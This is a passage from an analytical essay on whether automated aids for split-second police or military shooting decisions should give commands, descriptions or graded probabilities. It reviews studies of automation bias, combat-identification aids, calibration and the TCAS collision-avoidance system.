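Adam and colleagues argue that the flags gave people enough leeway to correct the model's faults. The clinicians' results fit that account fairly well. They gave some weight to the even-handed model's flags and none to the biased model's, perhaps because the biased model called for the police so often that its flags looked unreasonable. This is how people should respond to a well-worded aid. When the models gave recommendations instead, clinicians followed both about equally.

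The non-experts' results are less encouraging. The flags had no significant effect on their decisions even when the model was unbiased, so those decisions stayed fair because the non-experts largely ignored the aid. A gun detector with so little influence would neither cause wrongful shootings nor prevent missed threats. The experiment also doesn't show that either wording improved anyone's decisions, because the researchers measured disparities and agreement with the advice, not whether each choice was correct.

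Finding a significant disparity with recommendations but not with flags doesn't establish that the two wordings have different effects. In a rough direct comparison based on the published confidence intervals, the biased model's recommendations clearly influenced both clinicians and non-experts more than its flags did, and clearly produced a larger disparity against Muslim men. The difference between the wordings in the disparity against African-American men was not significant in either sample. Among clinicians using flags, the difference between responses to the even-handed model and the biased one also fell just short of significance.

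The design may also have widened the gap between recommendations and flags. Participants in the recommendation groups saw a message recommending either police or medical help, while those in the flag groups saw a warning when the model favoured police and nothing when it favoured medical help. Some of the recommendations' larger effect could therefore have come from the messages in favour of medical help. A flag reading "no risk of violence detected" would have made the comparison fairer.

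### Pooled results and a null finding

A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, should be a better guide than four experiments. The main one here covers 18 experiments, including those by Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues. It found a "lumberjack effect" (taller trees fall harder), meaning that the more of the job an aid does, the more it helps when it works and the worse people do when it fails.

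Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked each study's conditions by performance, based on which ones differed significantly, and correlated those ranks with the degree of automation. A correlation of 1 means that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 means that it always went with worse performance. The average was 0.51 while the aids worked and −0.34 after they failed. Six studies compared help with analysis against help with choosing an action, which is the difference between "possible handgun" and "recommend engage". In those studies, the correlation was 0.68 while the aids worked and −0.90 after they failed.

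The −0.90 is weaker evidence against directive language than it looks. Only two of those six studies measured performance after a failure. The same three researchers ran both, and one was the space-capsule experiment with engineering students. "Failure" here means that the aid broke down and people had to do the job by hand, as if the earpiece in the car park went dead. The −0.90 therefore doesn't measure what happens when a working aid wrongly tells someone to fire at a man holding a phone.

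The meta-analysis put cases in which people followed wrong advice in a separate category, together with tests of how well they understood the situation. More automation went with worse results in that category too, but the average correlation was only −0.29. Of the 11 studies that measured these outcomes, five showed a decline, four showed no effect and two showed an improvement. The meta-analysis therefore gives stronger support to the general trade-off than to the specific claim that wrong commands mislead people more than wrong descriptions do.

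Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, doubted that even the general trade-off holds outside simple laboratory tasks. They tested it with expert operators doing realistic work in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. The operators followed test procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. More support did not worsen their handling of a fault, and it improved their score on the researchers' measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

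Three of the four researchers behind the meta-analysis disagreed and wrote a reply with another colleague. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues objected mainly that a valve in the plant stuck but the computer support kept working, so the experiment could not show how operators cope when the support itself gives bad instructions. They also pointed out that the experiment had no measure of routine performance, that only eight crews worked in each condition, and that the awareness test covered which readings mattered but not what the readings were. The operators' ratings of their own experience did fit the trade-off. In a rejoinder, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept to their sceptical conclusion.

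The objection about the valve seems right when it comes to wording. Operators whose support keeps working while a valve sticks are like an officer whose camera correctly reports a gun, so their good performance is no evidence that people can safely receive wrong commands. But Jamieson and Skraaning had a point that the opposing evidence is thin. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, and Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unclear whether the effect holds in complex real work.

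Benk and Miller's 2026 experiment adds some support, because a recommendation shifted participants' threshold while evidence alone did not. As with the older studies, the main limitation here is that nobody had to decide quickly.

### What changed besides the wording

If "recommend engage" misleads people more than "possible handgun", the cause could be that it names an action or that it gives different information. Most of the experiments can't separate these two causes. In the targeting simulation, for example, people with the information display had to work out the best match themselves, while people with the most directive aid received an answer, so the two groups differed in how much work they did as well as in the words they read.

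The icing displays also differed in how easily a pilot could check them, and this difference may matter more to the officer. A pilot who saw that the ice was on the tail could compare this with the shaking he felt in the controls, whereas a pilot who saw only the proper response first had to work out the location from it. Descriptions may be safer partly because a person can check them against his own senses. An officer can look for a reported handgun, but he has nothing comparable to look for when the display shows only "fire".

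Adam and colleagues came closest to changing only the wording. Their instructions linked calling the police to the risk of violence, so flagging that risk implied the same action as recommending a call to the police. But only the flag gave a reason for that action. "Risk of violence" is also not a neutral description, since a designer could have flagged the man's distress or need for treatment instead. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI decision support, argues more generally that descriptive systems can also favour certain goals and values, which may conflict with the user's.

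A cleaner comparison for the car park would test "gun" against "fire". Both are one syllable, and both could come from the same classifier with the same cut-off. If the officers' rule were to fire whenever a gun appeared, the two words would carry the same information, and any difference in behaviour would come from the imperative. Real rules on the use of force require more than the presence of a gun, because a man holding one may not be threatening anyone, or may be another police officer. An officer who hears "gun" still has to judge those questions, whereas "fire" implies that somebody already has.

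### Checking, training and time

Participants in most of these studies had some way of checking the aid. The crisis-line volunteers could reread a summary as often as they liked. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, a later study that used a similar targeting task, researchers taught participants a procedure for verifying recommendations and told them that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable. The aid was wrong on 40 of 200 trials. People in such a study may follow bad advice partly because they didn't bother to verify it, but that can't explain the officer's errors because the officer has no verification procedure.

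The pilots in the icing experiment were in a position more like the officer's. In a survey for the same project, 93 per cent of 386 airline pilots said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, but a pilot can't see the tail from the cockpit. The pilots in the simulator had only the feel of the aircraft and a display that was wrong three times in ten. They were also working professionals dealing with an emergency in their own field. The experiment was small, with nine pilots in each group, and had nothing to do with weapons, but in some respects it is the most relevant of the four.

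Two of the four direct comparisons involved weapons, but only as symbols on a screen, and the participants were not at risk of being shot. The clinicians were experienced professionals making a decision that Adam and colleagues describe as not strictly medical. Their experience did not noticeably protect them from biased recommendations.

None of the four studies reproduced a half-second deadline. Adam and colleagues excluded anyone who finished their survey in under five minutes, which was sensible for an online study but removed the people who decided fastest. The effect of a severe deadline on the comparison is hard to predict. It should make correct commands more valuable, because the officer has no time to turn a description into an action. It could also make incorrect descriptions more dangerous, because he has less time to notice that they don't match what he sees.

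Johnson's shooting experiment suggests that the second effect is real. Trained officers with under a second to respond shot many more unarmed men after reading "armed". In the crisis-line experiment, "risk of violence" flags hardly affected the decisions of non-experts who could take their time. Both labels are descriptions, but the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. Still, the crisis-line results are a poor reason to assume that an officer in a hurry could disregard a false "possible handgun".

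Bragg and colleagues think commands may be preferable when a pilot has to respond at once to a problem such as a stall, even at the risk of some wrong actions. They favour status displays when a wrong action would have very severe consequences or when there is more time. The officer in the car park has to act at once, which favours a command, but he may kill a harmless man if he is wrong, which favours a status display. His situation also differs from a stall because a pilot who does nothing will probably crash, whereas an officer who holds fire has done the right thing if the object turns out to be a phone.

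## Probabilities and reliability statements when seconds count

The main alternative to a command is to tell the officer how far to trust what the aid reports. The aid can attach a probability to each report, or the officer can learn in advance how often it is right. Either way, he still decides how sure he must be before shooting, but only if he can take in the information before he has to act. At 150 words a minute, "handgun, seventy per cent" takes 1.6 seconds to hear. The players in Johnson's shooting game had 0.65 seconds to respond, so they would have heard only "handgun" and part of the number.

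Designers can shorten the message or give the officer some of the information before the encounter.

| Format | Example | Time it takes in the encounter | What the officer must already know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "Handgun, seventy per cent" | 1.6 seconds | How high a probability justifies shooting |
| Graded words | "Probable handgun" | 0.8 seconds | What range "probable" covers |
| Colour, icon or tone | Amber light | A fraction of a second | What amber means |
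| Overall reliability | "This system is right four times in five", told in training | None | Whether tonight resembles the conditions of the test |
| "Unknown" reply | "Unknown" | 0.4 seconds | What else, besides a threat, produces that reply |

The shorter formats require more learning beforehand. Percentages are also easy to misread, because "seventy per cent" could mean the classifier's confidence that this object is a gun, the share of its past reports that were right, or the share of real guns it detects.

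Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh (2026), in *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability*, separate model confidence, which concerns a single prediction, from reliability, which is a source's record over time. They start from this measure of reliability:

ω = α/(α + β + γ)

Here α is the amount of evidence that confirmed the source's reports, β the amount that contradicted them and γ the amount that left the matter open. An aid with 80 confirmed reports, 10 contradicted and 10 unresolved scores 0.8, although it was right in 89 per cent of the resolved cases. The score is therefore not the chance that the next report is right. In the researchers' system, users also choose how cautiously the score responds to new evidence, so two officers with the same aid and history could see different scores. In a search-and-rescue simulation, people who chose more cautious settings took longer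 to decide.

### Calibration

Probabilities are calibrated if things rated 80 per cent likely happen 80 per cent of the time. Engineers check this by collecting the images that the aid rated about 80 per cent likely to show a gun and counting how many do. A classifier's raw scores are often poorly calibrated, so engineers adjust them using images whose contents they know.

A calibrated aid can still be useless. Where 30 per cent of people are armed, an aid that reported "30 per cent" for everyone would be perfectly calibrated but would not help an officer distinguish armed people from unarmed ones. An aid can also be calibrated on average but make large errors in particular conditions. Suppose an aid gives equal numbers of daytime and night-time objects an 80 per cent chance of being guns, when 95 per cent of the daytime objects and 65 per cent of the night-time ones are guns. The aid is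 calibrated overall, but an object it rates at 80 per cent at night has only a 65 per cent chance of being a gun.

The engineers' adjustment works only while new cases resemble the ones they based it on. It fails if the share of people carrying weapons changes, as it did for the aid that was tuned where 30 per cent of people were armed but used where 5 per cent were. It can also fail if rain, a new lens or an unfamiliar type of phone changes what the camera picks up. The number on the display does not show whether the adjustment still works.

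A police department would need a lot of data to detect that calibration has failed. It would need about 250 "80 per cent" reports with confirmed outcomes to estimate the true share of guns among them to within five percentage points, and about 1,500 to estimate it to within two.

### Telling people how often the aid is wrong

People don't adjust well to an aid's reliability on their own. In Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues' *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems* (2001), 91 college students looked at 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. Some worked alone, and others had an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time. Relying on the aid too much was more common than relying on it too little (probabilities of 0.27 and 0.13), and this was true at every level of reliability. People who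 adjusted properly would have relied on the 60 per cent aid far less than on the 90 per cent one.

A Canadian defence project tested whether it helps to tell people how reliable a decision aid is. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises the project's experiments, including one by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands in which participants decided whether to shoot in a simulated combat task. Their aid was modelled on a rifle-mounted device that recognises friendly soldiers. Participants had difficulty estimating its reliability, but when the researchers told them the true figure, they came to trust and rely on the aid appropriately.

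Wang and colleagues judged what was "appropriate" by calculating the best criterion for each version of the aid and comparing it with the one participants used.

A later experiment in the project compared ways of displaying reliability. A graphic that faded as reliability fell improved participants' ability to tell friends from enemies. Participants also relied on the aid more appropriately when one element combined the identification with its reliability than when the two appeared separately. Someone in a hurry may look only once, and a combined symbol shows him both the identification and how far to trust it. The drawback of fading is that the officer in the car park may not notice a faint symbol.

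Knowing about a flaw doesn't always protect people from it. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), 24 volunteers played a soldier guarding a checkpoint in a modified video game. They had to shoot enemies and spare friends, who differed in uniform, weapon, walk and whether they were aiming a rifle. In some rounds they had a light on the rifle that turned blue when they checked a friend, and in others a hand-held map that marked friends with blue dots. With either aid, they shot more of the enemies and fewer of the friends than without one, and neither aid was clearly better.

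The researchers ran a second experiment in which the map lagged ten seconds behind events. Participants shot many more friends and still shot more than 90 per cent of enemies. They had become more inclined to shoot, but their ability to tell friends from enemies had not changed significantly. In the next round the researchers told them about the lag, and they shot friends about as often as before.

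The warning may have failed because it was hard to use. A person walking normally covers about 14 metres in ten seconds, so a friend could be standing where the map showed nobody. To correct for this, participants would have had to work out where each dot should have been. By contrast, someone who learns that an aid is right 60 per cent of the time only has to give its messages less weight. If that is the reason, a reliability statement for the officer should tell him what to do differently, so that he has nothing to work out while the man is drawing.

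### When the only answers are "friend" and "unknown"

The blue light and the rifle-mounted aid both imitate technology that the US Army developed after friendly fire killed 35 Americans in the 1991 Gulf War. The soldier aims at a target and sends a coded signal. If the target has a working transponder, it replies and the soldier gets the answer "friend". If no valid reply arrives, the answer is "unknown". The vehicle version takes less than a second.

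Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, tested a simulated combat identification aid for foot soldiers in a live-fire experiment. Twelve US military police fired at pop-up targets 75 to 200 metres away, which stayed up for three to four seconds or until hit. Each run had ten threats in tiger-stripe camouflage and five friends in standard army camouflage. When the shooter pressed a switch on the rifle, the aid said either "friend" three times or "unknown". One version of the aid recognised all five friends and another recognised only three. Kogler told the shooters before each run which version they had. He also varied their vision with goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 per cent of the light.

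| Light through the goggles | Friends shot, no aid | Friends shot, aid that recognised 60% of friends | Friends shot, aid that recognised all friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 of 60 | 9 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| 10% | 22 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| 2% | 41 of 60 | 17 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The perfect aid eliminated friendly fire and did not slow the shooters. They averaged 3.3 seconds to fire at a threat with an aid, including 1.9 seconds to question the target, and 3.4 seconds without one. They missed roughly a tenth of the threats with or without it. "Friend" only describes the target's status, but it did as much as "hold fire" could have, presumably because it leaves only one sensible action. This is some of the best evidence that a short description can work as well as a command, although 3.3 seconds is far longer than the officer has.

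The less reliable aid more than halved the number of friends shot, from 83 to 38, but it probably protected only the friends it recognised. It labelled two friends "unknown" in each run, and no shooter using it hit more than two friends in a run. If all 38 were among the 72 friends labelled "unknown", the shooters hit 53 per cent of that group, compared with 46 per cent of all friends when they had no aid. In that case, unrecognised friends were no safer with the aid, and possibly in slightly more danger.

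Users of a device that can answer only "friend" or "unknown" can easily take "unknown" to mean "enemy". They have to decide whether to shoot, and because "friend" means no, "unknown" seems to mean yes. On Kogler's range this was also a reasonable guess, since two thirds of all targets were threats, as were ten of the twelve (83 per cent) that the less reliable aid labelled "unknown". The shooters weren't given that second figure. The stated reliability of 60 per cent was the share of friends that the aid recognised, not the chance that "unknown" meant a threat. The shooters also relied on the aid most when they could see least. By their own estimates, what they saw contributed a little over half of the decision in the clearest goggles and under a fifth in the darkest.

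The bet would be much worse on a street with civilians, who carry no transponders. If five friends, five enemies and five civilians were present, an aid that recognised every friend would still label ten people "unknown", five of them civilians. Friends with flat batteries or broken antennas would get the same label, as would allies without transponders. An earlier estimate put hardware reliability at nearly 99 per cent, but Kogler expected it to be lower in the field for such reasons. His range had no civilian targets, and players in Bryant and Smith's game had to tell friends from enemies, so neither study measured how often people shoot civilians labelled "unknown".

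An aid in the car park that recognised only phones would have the same weakness. "Phone" would be a clear reason to hold fire, but officers would soon learn to read silence as "gun".

Better wording might help. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, argues that automated identification has to convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance. An aid might report "unknown" both when it has strong evidence on each side and when it has none, though the user has more reason to look for a deciding clue in the first case and to ignore the aid in the second. The article concerns targets beyond the horizon, where staff may have time to read such distinctions. For a soldier with three seconds, "no reply" might be a better message than "unknown" because it reports what the device observed and sounds less like a category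 of person.

### Graded alarms

An ordinary alarm has two states, alert and silence, while a graded alarm has three or more, such as red, amber and green. The extra levels don't make the detector more accurate, but they preserve information that a two-state alarm discards.

Suppose an aid gives each object a score. Phones average 0 and guns average 2, in standard deviations, so the aid's d' is 2. It monitors 1,000 people, of whom 300 are armed. The two-state alarm sounds if the score is above 1. The graded alarm shows red above 1.6, green below 0.4 and amber in between.

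| Signal | Armed people | Unarmed people | Chance of a gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 252 | 111 | 69% |
| Silence | 48 | 589 | 7.5% |
| Red | 197 | 38 | 84% |
| Amber | 87 | 203 | 30% |
| Green | 16 | 459 | 3% |

Red passes the 80 per cent threshold set by the earlier four-to-one ratio and the ordinary alert doesn't, but red covers 55 fewer armed people.

An amber light means a 30 per cent chance that the person is armed. That is the same as the share of people who are armed in general, so the aid adds nothing and the officer must rely on what he sees. But people are used to amber as a warning, and an officer who read it that way would become readier to shoot for no reason, so a grey light or no light might be safer.

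Wilchek and colleagues suggest something similar for headsets, a halo around the edge of the user's view that changes colour or intensity to show whether to treat a source with caution, moderate trust or full trust. They say it's still an open question how best to show reliability in a headset. Kogler's shooters and Bryant and Smith's players never had a middle level, so their results don't show whether people can use one in half a second.

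### Cues that point at a target

Armies are also interested in displays that mark a target directly. In the journal of DSIAC, a US defence information centre, Larkin, Geuss and colleagues (2020) published recommendations for displays that help soldiers on foot recognise targets. An arrow pointing at a man contains no words and specifies no action, so it is formally status information, but to someone holding a rifle it may look a lot like an instruction.

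In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues tested how closely people check such cues. They gave 56 psychology students a headset that overlays images on the real world and asked them to find objects made of toy blocks in a room containing 48 of them. Before each search, the student studied a picture of the target for five seconds. The headset then showed an arrow pointing to the object, a small map with the object marked, a picture of the object, or nothing. For half the students, the cue was wrong 17 per cent of the time. On those trials, the target was missing and the cue indicated a similar object, so the right response was to report the target missing. The researchers had warned these students that the cues might not be perfectly reliable.

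Without a cue, students were right about 65 per cent of the time. Among students given imperfect cues, accuracy with the arrow was 89 per cent when it was correct and 13 per cent when it was wrong. With the picture, accuracy was 80 per cent when it was correct and 43 per cent when it was wrong. The map misled people about as badly as the arrow.

The arrow was therefore 9 points better than the picture when correct and 30 points worse when wrong. By the break-even formula used earlier for commands, the arrow is the better cue if it is right more than 77 per cent of the time. It was right 83 per cent of the time in the experiment, and overall accuracy was slightly higher with the arrow than with the picture, at about 76 per cent against 74. If the extra errors caused by wrong cues counted four times as much as other errors, the arrow would have to be right 93 per cent of the time to break even.

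Students with the picture could compare the object in front of them with it, while those with the arrow had to rely on memory. Checking the object against the picture took time, and students were slower with the picture than with no cue at all. The officer in the car park would not have time to use such a cue. He also needs it less, since he knows what a gun looks like and his difficulty is seeing what is in the hand.

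Warden and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which soldiers received cues to possible enemies that were right 85 per cent of the time. An arrow in a headset helped the soldiers more than a hand-held display when the cue was correct, but misled them more when it pointed to something that wasn't a target. Headset cues also made people less likely to notice high-priority threats that the aid had not marked. A cue can therefore lead to both a wrongful shot at the person it marks and a missed threat elsewhere.

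The location of a cue may matter as much as its reliability. A thin outline around the man's hand would draw the officer's eyes to what he has to check, while a red box around the man's whole body would single him out without giving the officer anything in particular to examine.

### Whether a few trained levels would be enough

Opponents of probabilities have a good case in split-second encounters. A spoken percentage takes too long, and the officer may misunderstand what it refers to. It can also suggest more precision than anyone has. An officer with an 80 per cent threshold would treat "79" and "81" differently, though it would take thousands of confirmed cases to show that the difference was real. Opponents could add that a number shifts responsibility to the officer. If he shoots a man holding a phone after hearing "70 per cent", the manufacturer can point out that its product gave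 a 30 per cent chance of error, and the officer must defend a judgement he made in half a second.

Replacing the percentage with a few levels solves most of these problems. Officers can recognise a tone or colour in a fraction of a second, and their department can teach them one meaning for each signal. Wide levels don't imply precision that the data can't support. The department can also choose the boundaries between levels in advance and take responsibility for them. An air-defence crew with four minutes to decide could still have the percentage on a screen.

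Deciding what red permits is difficult. If the department tells officers that red means the evidence is strong enough to shoot, red becomes a recommendation, with the drawbacks of directive language but without the clarity of the word "fire". If it tells them only that a gun is likely, they still have to judge whether the man is threatening anyone, but they may come to treat red as permission to shoot anyway. Kogler's shooters seem to have fired at about half of the friends labeled "unknown", even though that label was never an instruction to shoot.

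## Cockpit warnings, where commands work

The strongest case for directive language comes from airliners. When two of them are on course to collide, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) gives the crew a command to climb, descend or level off, and the rules require the pilots to respond within seconds. The United States has required TCAS on airliners with more than 30 seats since 1993. Unlike the icing displays, which pilots used only in a simulator, TCAS has been used in millions of hours of real flying.

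### From a status alert to a command

TCAS depends on transponders, the radio devices aircraft use to answer air traffic control's radar. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains in a booklet that TCAS sends its own queries to nearby transponders and uses the replies to work out each aircraft's distance and altitude. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time until the two aircraft are closest. For two airliners 10 kilometres apart and closing at 400 metres a second, that is 25 seconds.

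The crew first gets a traffic alert, which is status information, 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, according to the *ACAS Safety Letter* (2002) from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic. The alert helps the pilots look for the other aircraft and prepares them for a command. If the danger persists, TCAS issues a "resolution advisory", typically with 25 to 30 seconds left, according to *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 Using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator* (Chludzinski, 2009). Despite its name, the advisory is a command in the sense used here, because the voice in the cockpit uses the imperative ("Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend").

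TCAS chooses between a climb and a descent by calculating how much vertical separation each would produce. It aims for 300 to 700 feet (roughly 90 to 210 metres) with as little change to the flight path as possible, according to 2024 FAA slides. If both directions would work, it picks the one that doesn't take the aircraft through the other aircraft's altitude. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate their commands over a data link so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

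The crew should start to respond within five seconds. An aircraft in level flight then needs about three seconds to reach the required rate of descent, which leaves 17 to 22 seconds for the two aircraft to move apart. If TCAS then reverses its command, the crew has only 2.5 seconds to react. Five seconds is about ten times what the officer in the car park has. An air-defence crew with a missile 50 seconds away is in a position more like the pilots'.

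### The command that pilots misread

For years the most common command was "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". It always meant that the crew should climb or descend more slowly, but the voice gave neither the direction nor the amount. The pilot had to read an instrument to learn whether the rate should be 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet a minute. *TCAS version 7.1* (2012), a leaflet from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, puts this command at up to two thirds of all advisories. Monitoring in Europe found as many as 23 cases a year in which pilots sped up instead of slowing down. Learmount, in *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts*, describes a near-collision in which the pilot of an Airbus A319 responded by climbing much faster.

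European specialists found that retraining alone had not solved the problem, according to AeroSafety World's *Separation Anxiety* (2009). Version 7.1 of TCAS therefore replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off", which names one familiar manoeuvre. Europe required the new version on new aircraft from March 2012 and on older ones from December 2015. It now accepts either version 7.1 or the newer ACAS Xa/Xo, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025). But many aircraft in the United States still use older versions, according to *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* on the aviation safety site SKYbrary.

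This history shows that a command can fail badly if the person still has to work out what to do. It isn't evidence that commands work better than descriptions, because both phrases are commands. The change also simplified the action, since "level off" always means zero vertical speed, while "adjust" could mean any of four rates. Some of the benefit may have come from the simpler action rather than the clearer words.

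MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested TCAS version 7.1 on about 8.4 million simulated encounters between two aircraft. Chludzinski counted a failure whenever the aircraft passed with less than 100 feet between them vertically. When one pilot ignored TCAS, the new version prevented 648 failures that occurred with the old one and caused 40 new ones. Against aircraft without TCAS, it prevented 223 and caused 18. When both pilots obeyed, it prevented none and caused 23, mostly involving very fast climbs or descents. Most of the improvement seems to have come from better rules for reversing a command. The switch to "level off" fixed problems in 60 encounters and caused them in 17.

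The simulation's designers timed the manoeuvres to be as difficult as possible for TCAS, so these counts are not accident rates. The simulation also did not test whether pilots understand the new words. Each simulated pilot either obeyed perfectly or ignored the command, and none misread "adjust" and went the wrong way. The 60 successes came from the firmer manoeuvre and its effect on later commands.

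### How often crews obey

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace to check how crews responded to commands. The researchers looked at each aircraft eight seconds after the command, to allow for reaction time and the time an aircraft needs to change its rate of climb.

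| Command | Followed | Too weak | No response | Opposite | Too strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level off, while descending | 69% | 23% | 3% | 0% | 5% |
| Level off, while climbing | 62% | 32% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| Descend | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
| Climb | 29% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
| All of these | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 4% |

An earlier analysis, *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), reported much worse results, with crews following 38 per cent of commands and doing the opposite in 34 per cent. But its method counted a crew as disobeying "level off" if the aircraft was still climbing after eight seconds, even if its climb was already slowing. Under the newer method recommended by IATA, the airlines' trade association, only one of 759 crews told to level off did the opposite. The new wording has probably almost eliminated the wrong-way response, although the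 older figure of 23 cases a year came from a different kind of monitoring.

"Level off" may also work well because the crew was about to do it anyway. TCAS often issues it when an aircraft is rapidly approaching its assigned altitude and would have levelled off a safe 1,000 feet from the other aircraft. "Climb" and "descend" are more likely to conflict with the crew's plan. Of 38 crews who were flying level when TCAS issued a climb or descend command, 24 had not responded after eight seconds and only two had followed the command fully. An officer who is about to shoot when he hears "hold fire" would also have to abandon his plan, and he would have far less time to do it.

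Michalski and Drozdowski didn't investigate why crews failed to comply. Lack of practice is one possible reason, since the earlier analysis found only one advisory per 6,567 flight hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that pilots complied fully in 68 per cent of test runs. A training programme improved compliance, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

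According to safety studies cited by the FAA, TCAS reduces near-collisions by more than 90 percent, though it causes a few that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The benefit is probably smaller in practice because pilots don't always respond as the system expects. Partial obedience still helps, since a pilot who climbs too slowly gains some separation, but an officer can't partly obey a command to fire or hold fire.

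### Überlingen

In July 2002 a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. TCAS had ordered the Russian crew to climb, but they followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, as Bloomberg describes. The DHL crew were also descending, because their own TCAS had ordered it. The two units' commands were compatible, but they could only work as intended if both crews followed them.

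A flaw in TCAS contributed. The version then in use could reverse a command if the other aircraft was not responding, but not while the two aircraft were within 100 feet of each other vertically. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) explains that the later version fixes this by detecting that one crew is not complying and ordering the other to reverse, for example with "Climb, climb NOW".

The month after the collision, the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, asked governments in *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002) to make sure that pilots never manoeuvre against a TCAS command, even if a controller tells them to. This makes sense because the other crew may already be carrying out its half of a joint plan, so a pilot who departs from that plan can cause a collision even if his choice would have been reasonable in isolation. This reason for obeying a command doesn't apply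 in the car park, because the man with the dark object is not following the other half of a plan.

### Whether "fire" meets the same conditions

TCAS commands work under five conditions. Engineers have measured how well the system performs, other aircraft cooperate, the manoeuvre causes little disruption and is reversible, pilots train a single response, and a rule determines which instruction takes priority.

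Commands work in the cockpit mainly because a mistaken one does little harm. Radar analysis cited by the FAA found that 90 per cent of advisories required a height change of less than 300 feet, and IATA guidance requires the crew to return to its assigned level once the danger has passed. If an unnecessary climb is a thousandth as bad as a collision, the decision rule used earlier for shooting makes climbing worthwhile whenever the chance of a collision is above about 0.1 per cent. TCAS can therefore be worth obeying even if it is often wrong, as in a sense it is. Two thirds of the advisories in Drozdowski and Michalski's sample were "level off", and many of those would have involved aircraft that controllers had already separated correctly. No police force could use a system that said "fire" unnecessarily that often.

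Reliability is also much easier to measure for TCAS. In 1982 Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours with its displays hidden from the pilots, while observers monitored what it would have advised. In a second trial of about 1,200 hours, the pilots could see the displays. Developers also ran millions of simulations. Engineers can work out whether two aircraft would have come too close by reconstructing their positions and speeds. But whether an officer should have fired also depends on what the other person intended, and if the officer shoots them, nobody can observe what they would have done next. A police department could measure how well a camera recognises handguns, but that wouldn't establish how reliable a command to fire would be.

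TCAS depends on cooperation from other aircraft and gives no protection against one without a working transponder. A decision aid for lethal force gets no such cooperation from a suspect, and a dangerous suspect has good reason to hide his weapon.

Training could make officers shoot when they hear "fire", but the better the training worked, the less they would decide for themselves. Aviation is already moving some of the response from pilots to machines. Airbus offers a function that uses the autopilot and flight director to help crews follow TCAS commands. Pritchett and Fleming found that automating the response increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance in one kind of climb. Automating the decision to fire a gun would turn the decision aid into an autonomous weapon.

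The rule on whose instruction prevails raises a similar problem. If an officer had to obey "fire" regardless of what he saw, he would have to shoot a man he could see was holding a phone. If he could act on what he saw instead, "fire" would in effect be a recommendation, even though it is phrased as a command. Even with TCAS, US crews may decline a command that they believe would endanger the flight.

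### The case for "hold fire"

"Hold fire" meets more of these conditions. An officer who holds fire can still shoot a moment later, but he can't take back a shot. The command can rely on the target's cooperation, as with the transponder that answered "friend" in Kogler's experiment. It also requires less evidence about intentions, because a man's holding only a phone is usually enough reason not to shoot him. Engineers can therefore test most of what "hold fire" depends on by checking how often the aid misclassifies guns as phones. Officers could also practice one response to it, such as taking the finger off the trigger and moving to cover.

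A rough calculation shows how much the choice of command matters. Without an aid, the officer in the earlier example shoots 84 per cent of armed people and 16 per cent of unarmed ones. Suppose he now has an aid that classifies 90 per cent of guns and 90 per cent of phones correctly. The aid gives only one command, either "hold fire" when it detects a phone or "fire" when it detects a gun, and is otherwise silent. The calculation assumes that the officer always obeys and that his mistakes are independent of the aid's.

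| Share of people armed | Aid | Unarmed people shot, per 1,000 encounters | Missed threats, per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | 112 | 48 |
| 30% | "Hold fire" only | 11 | 73 |
| 30% | "Fire" only | 171 | 5 |
| 5% | None | 152 | 8 |
| 5% | "Hold fire" only | 15 | 12 |
| 5% | "Fire" only | 232 | 1 |

Where 30 per cent of people are armed, "hold fire" prevents about 101 wrongful shootings and adds about 25 missed threats. It is better than no aid unless a missed threat is more than four times as bad as a wrongful shooting. "Fire" is better than no aid only if a missed threat is at least 1.4 times as bad. Where 5 per cent are armed, those thresholds rise to about 33 and 11, which strengthens the case for "hold fire" and weakens the case for "fire". In practice, "hold fire" would help less if officers started to treat silence as permission to shoot, or if they and the camera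 misread the same objects.

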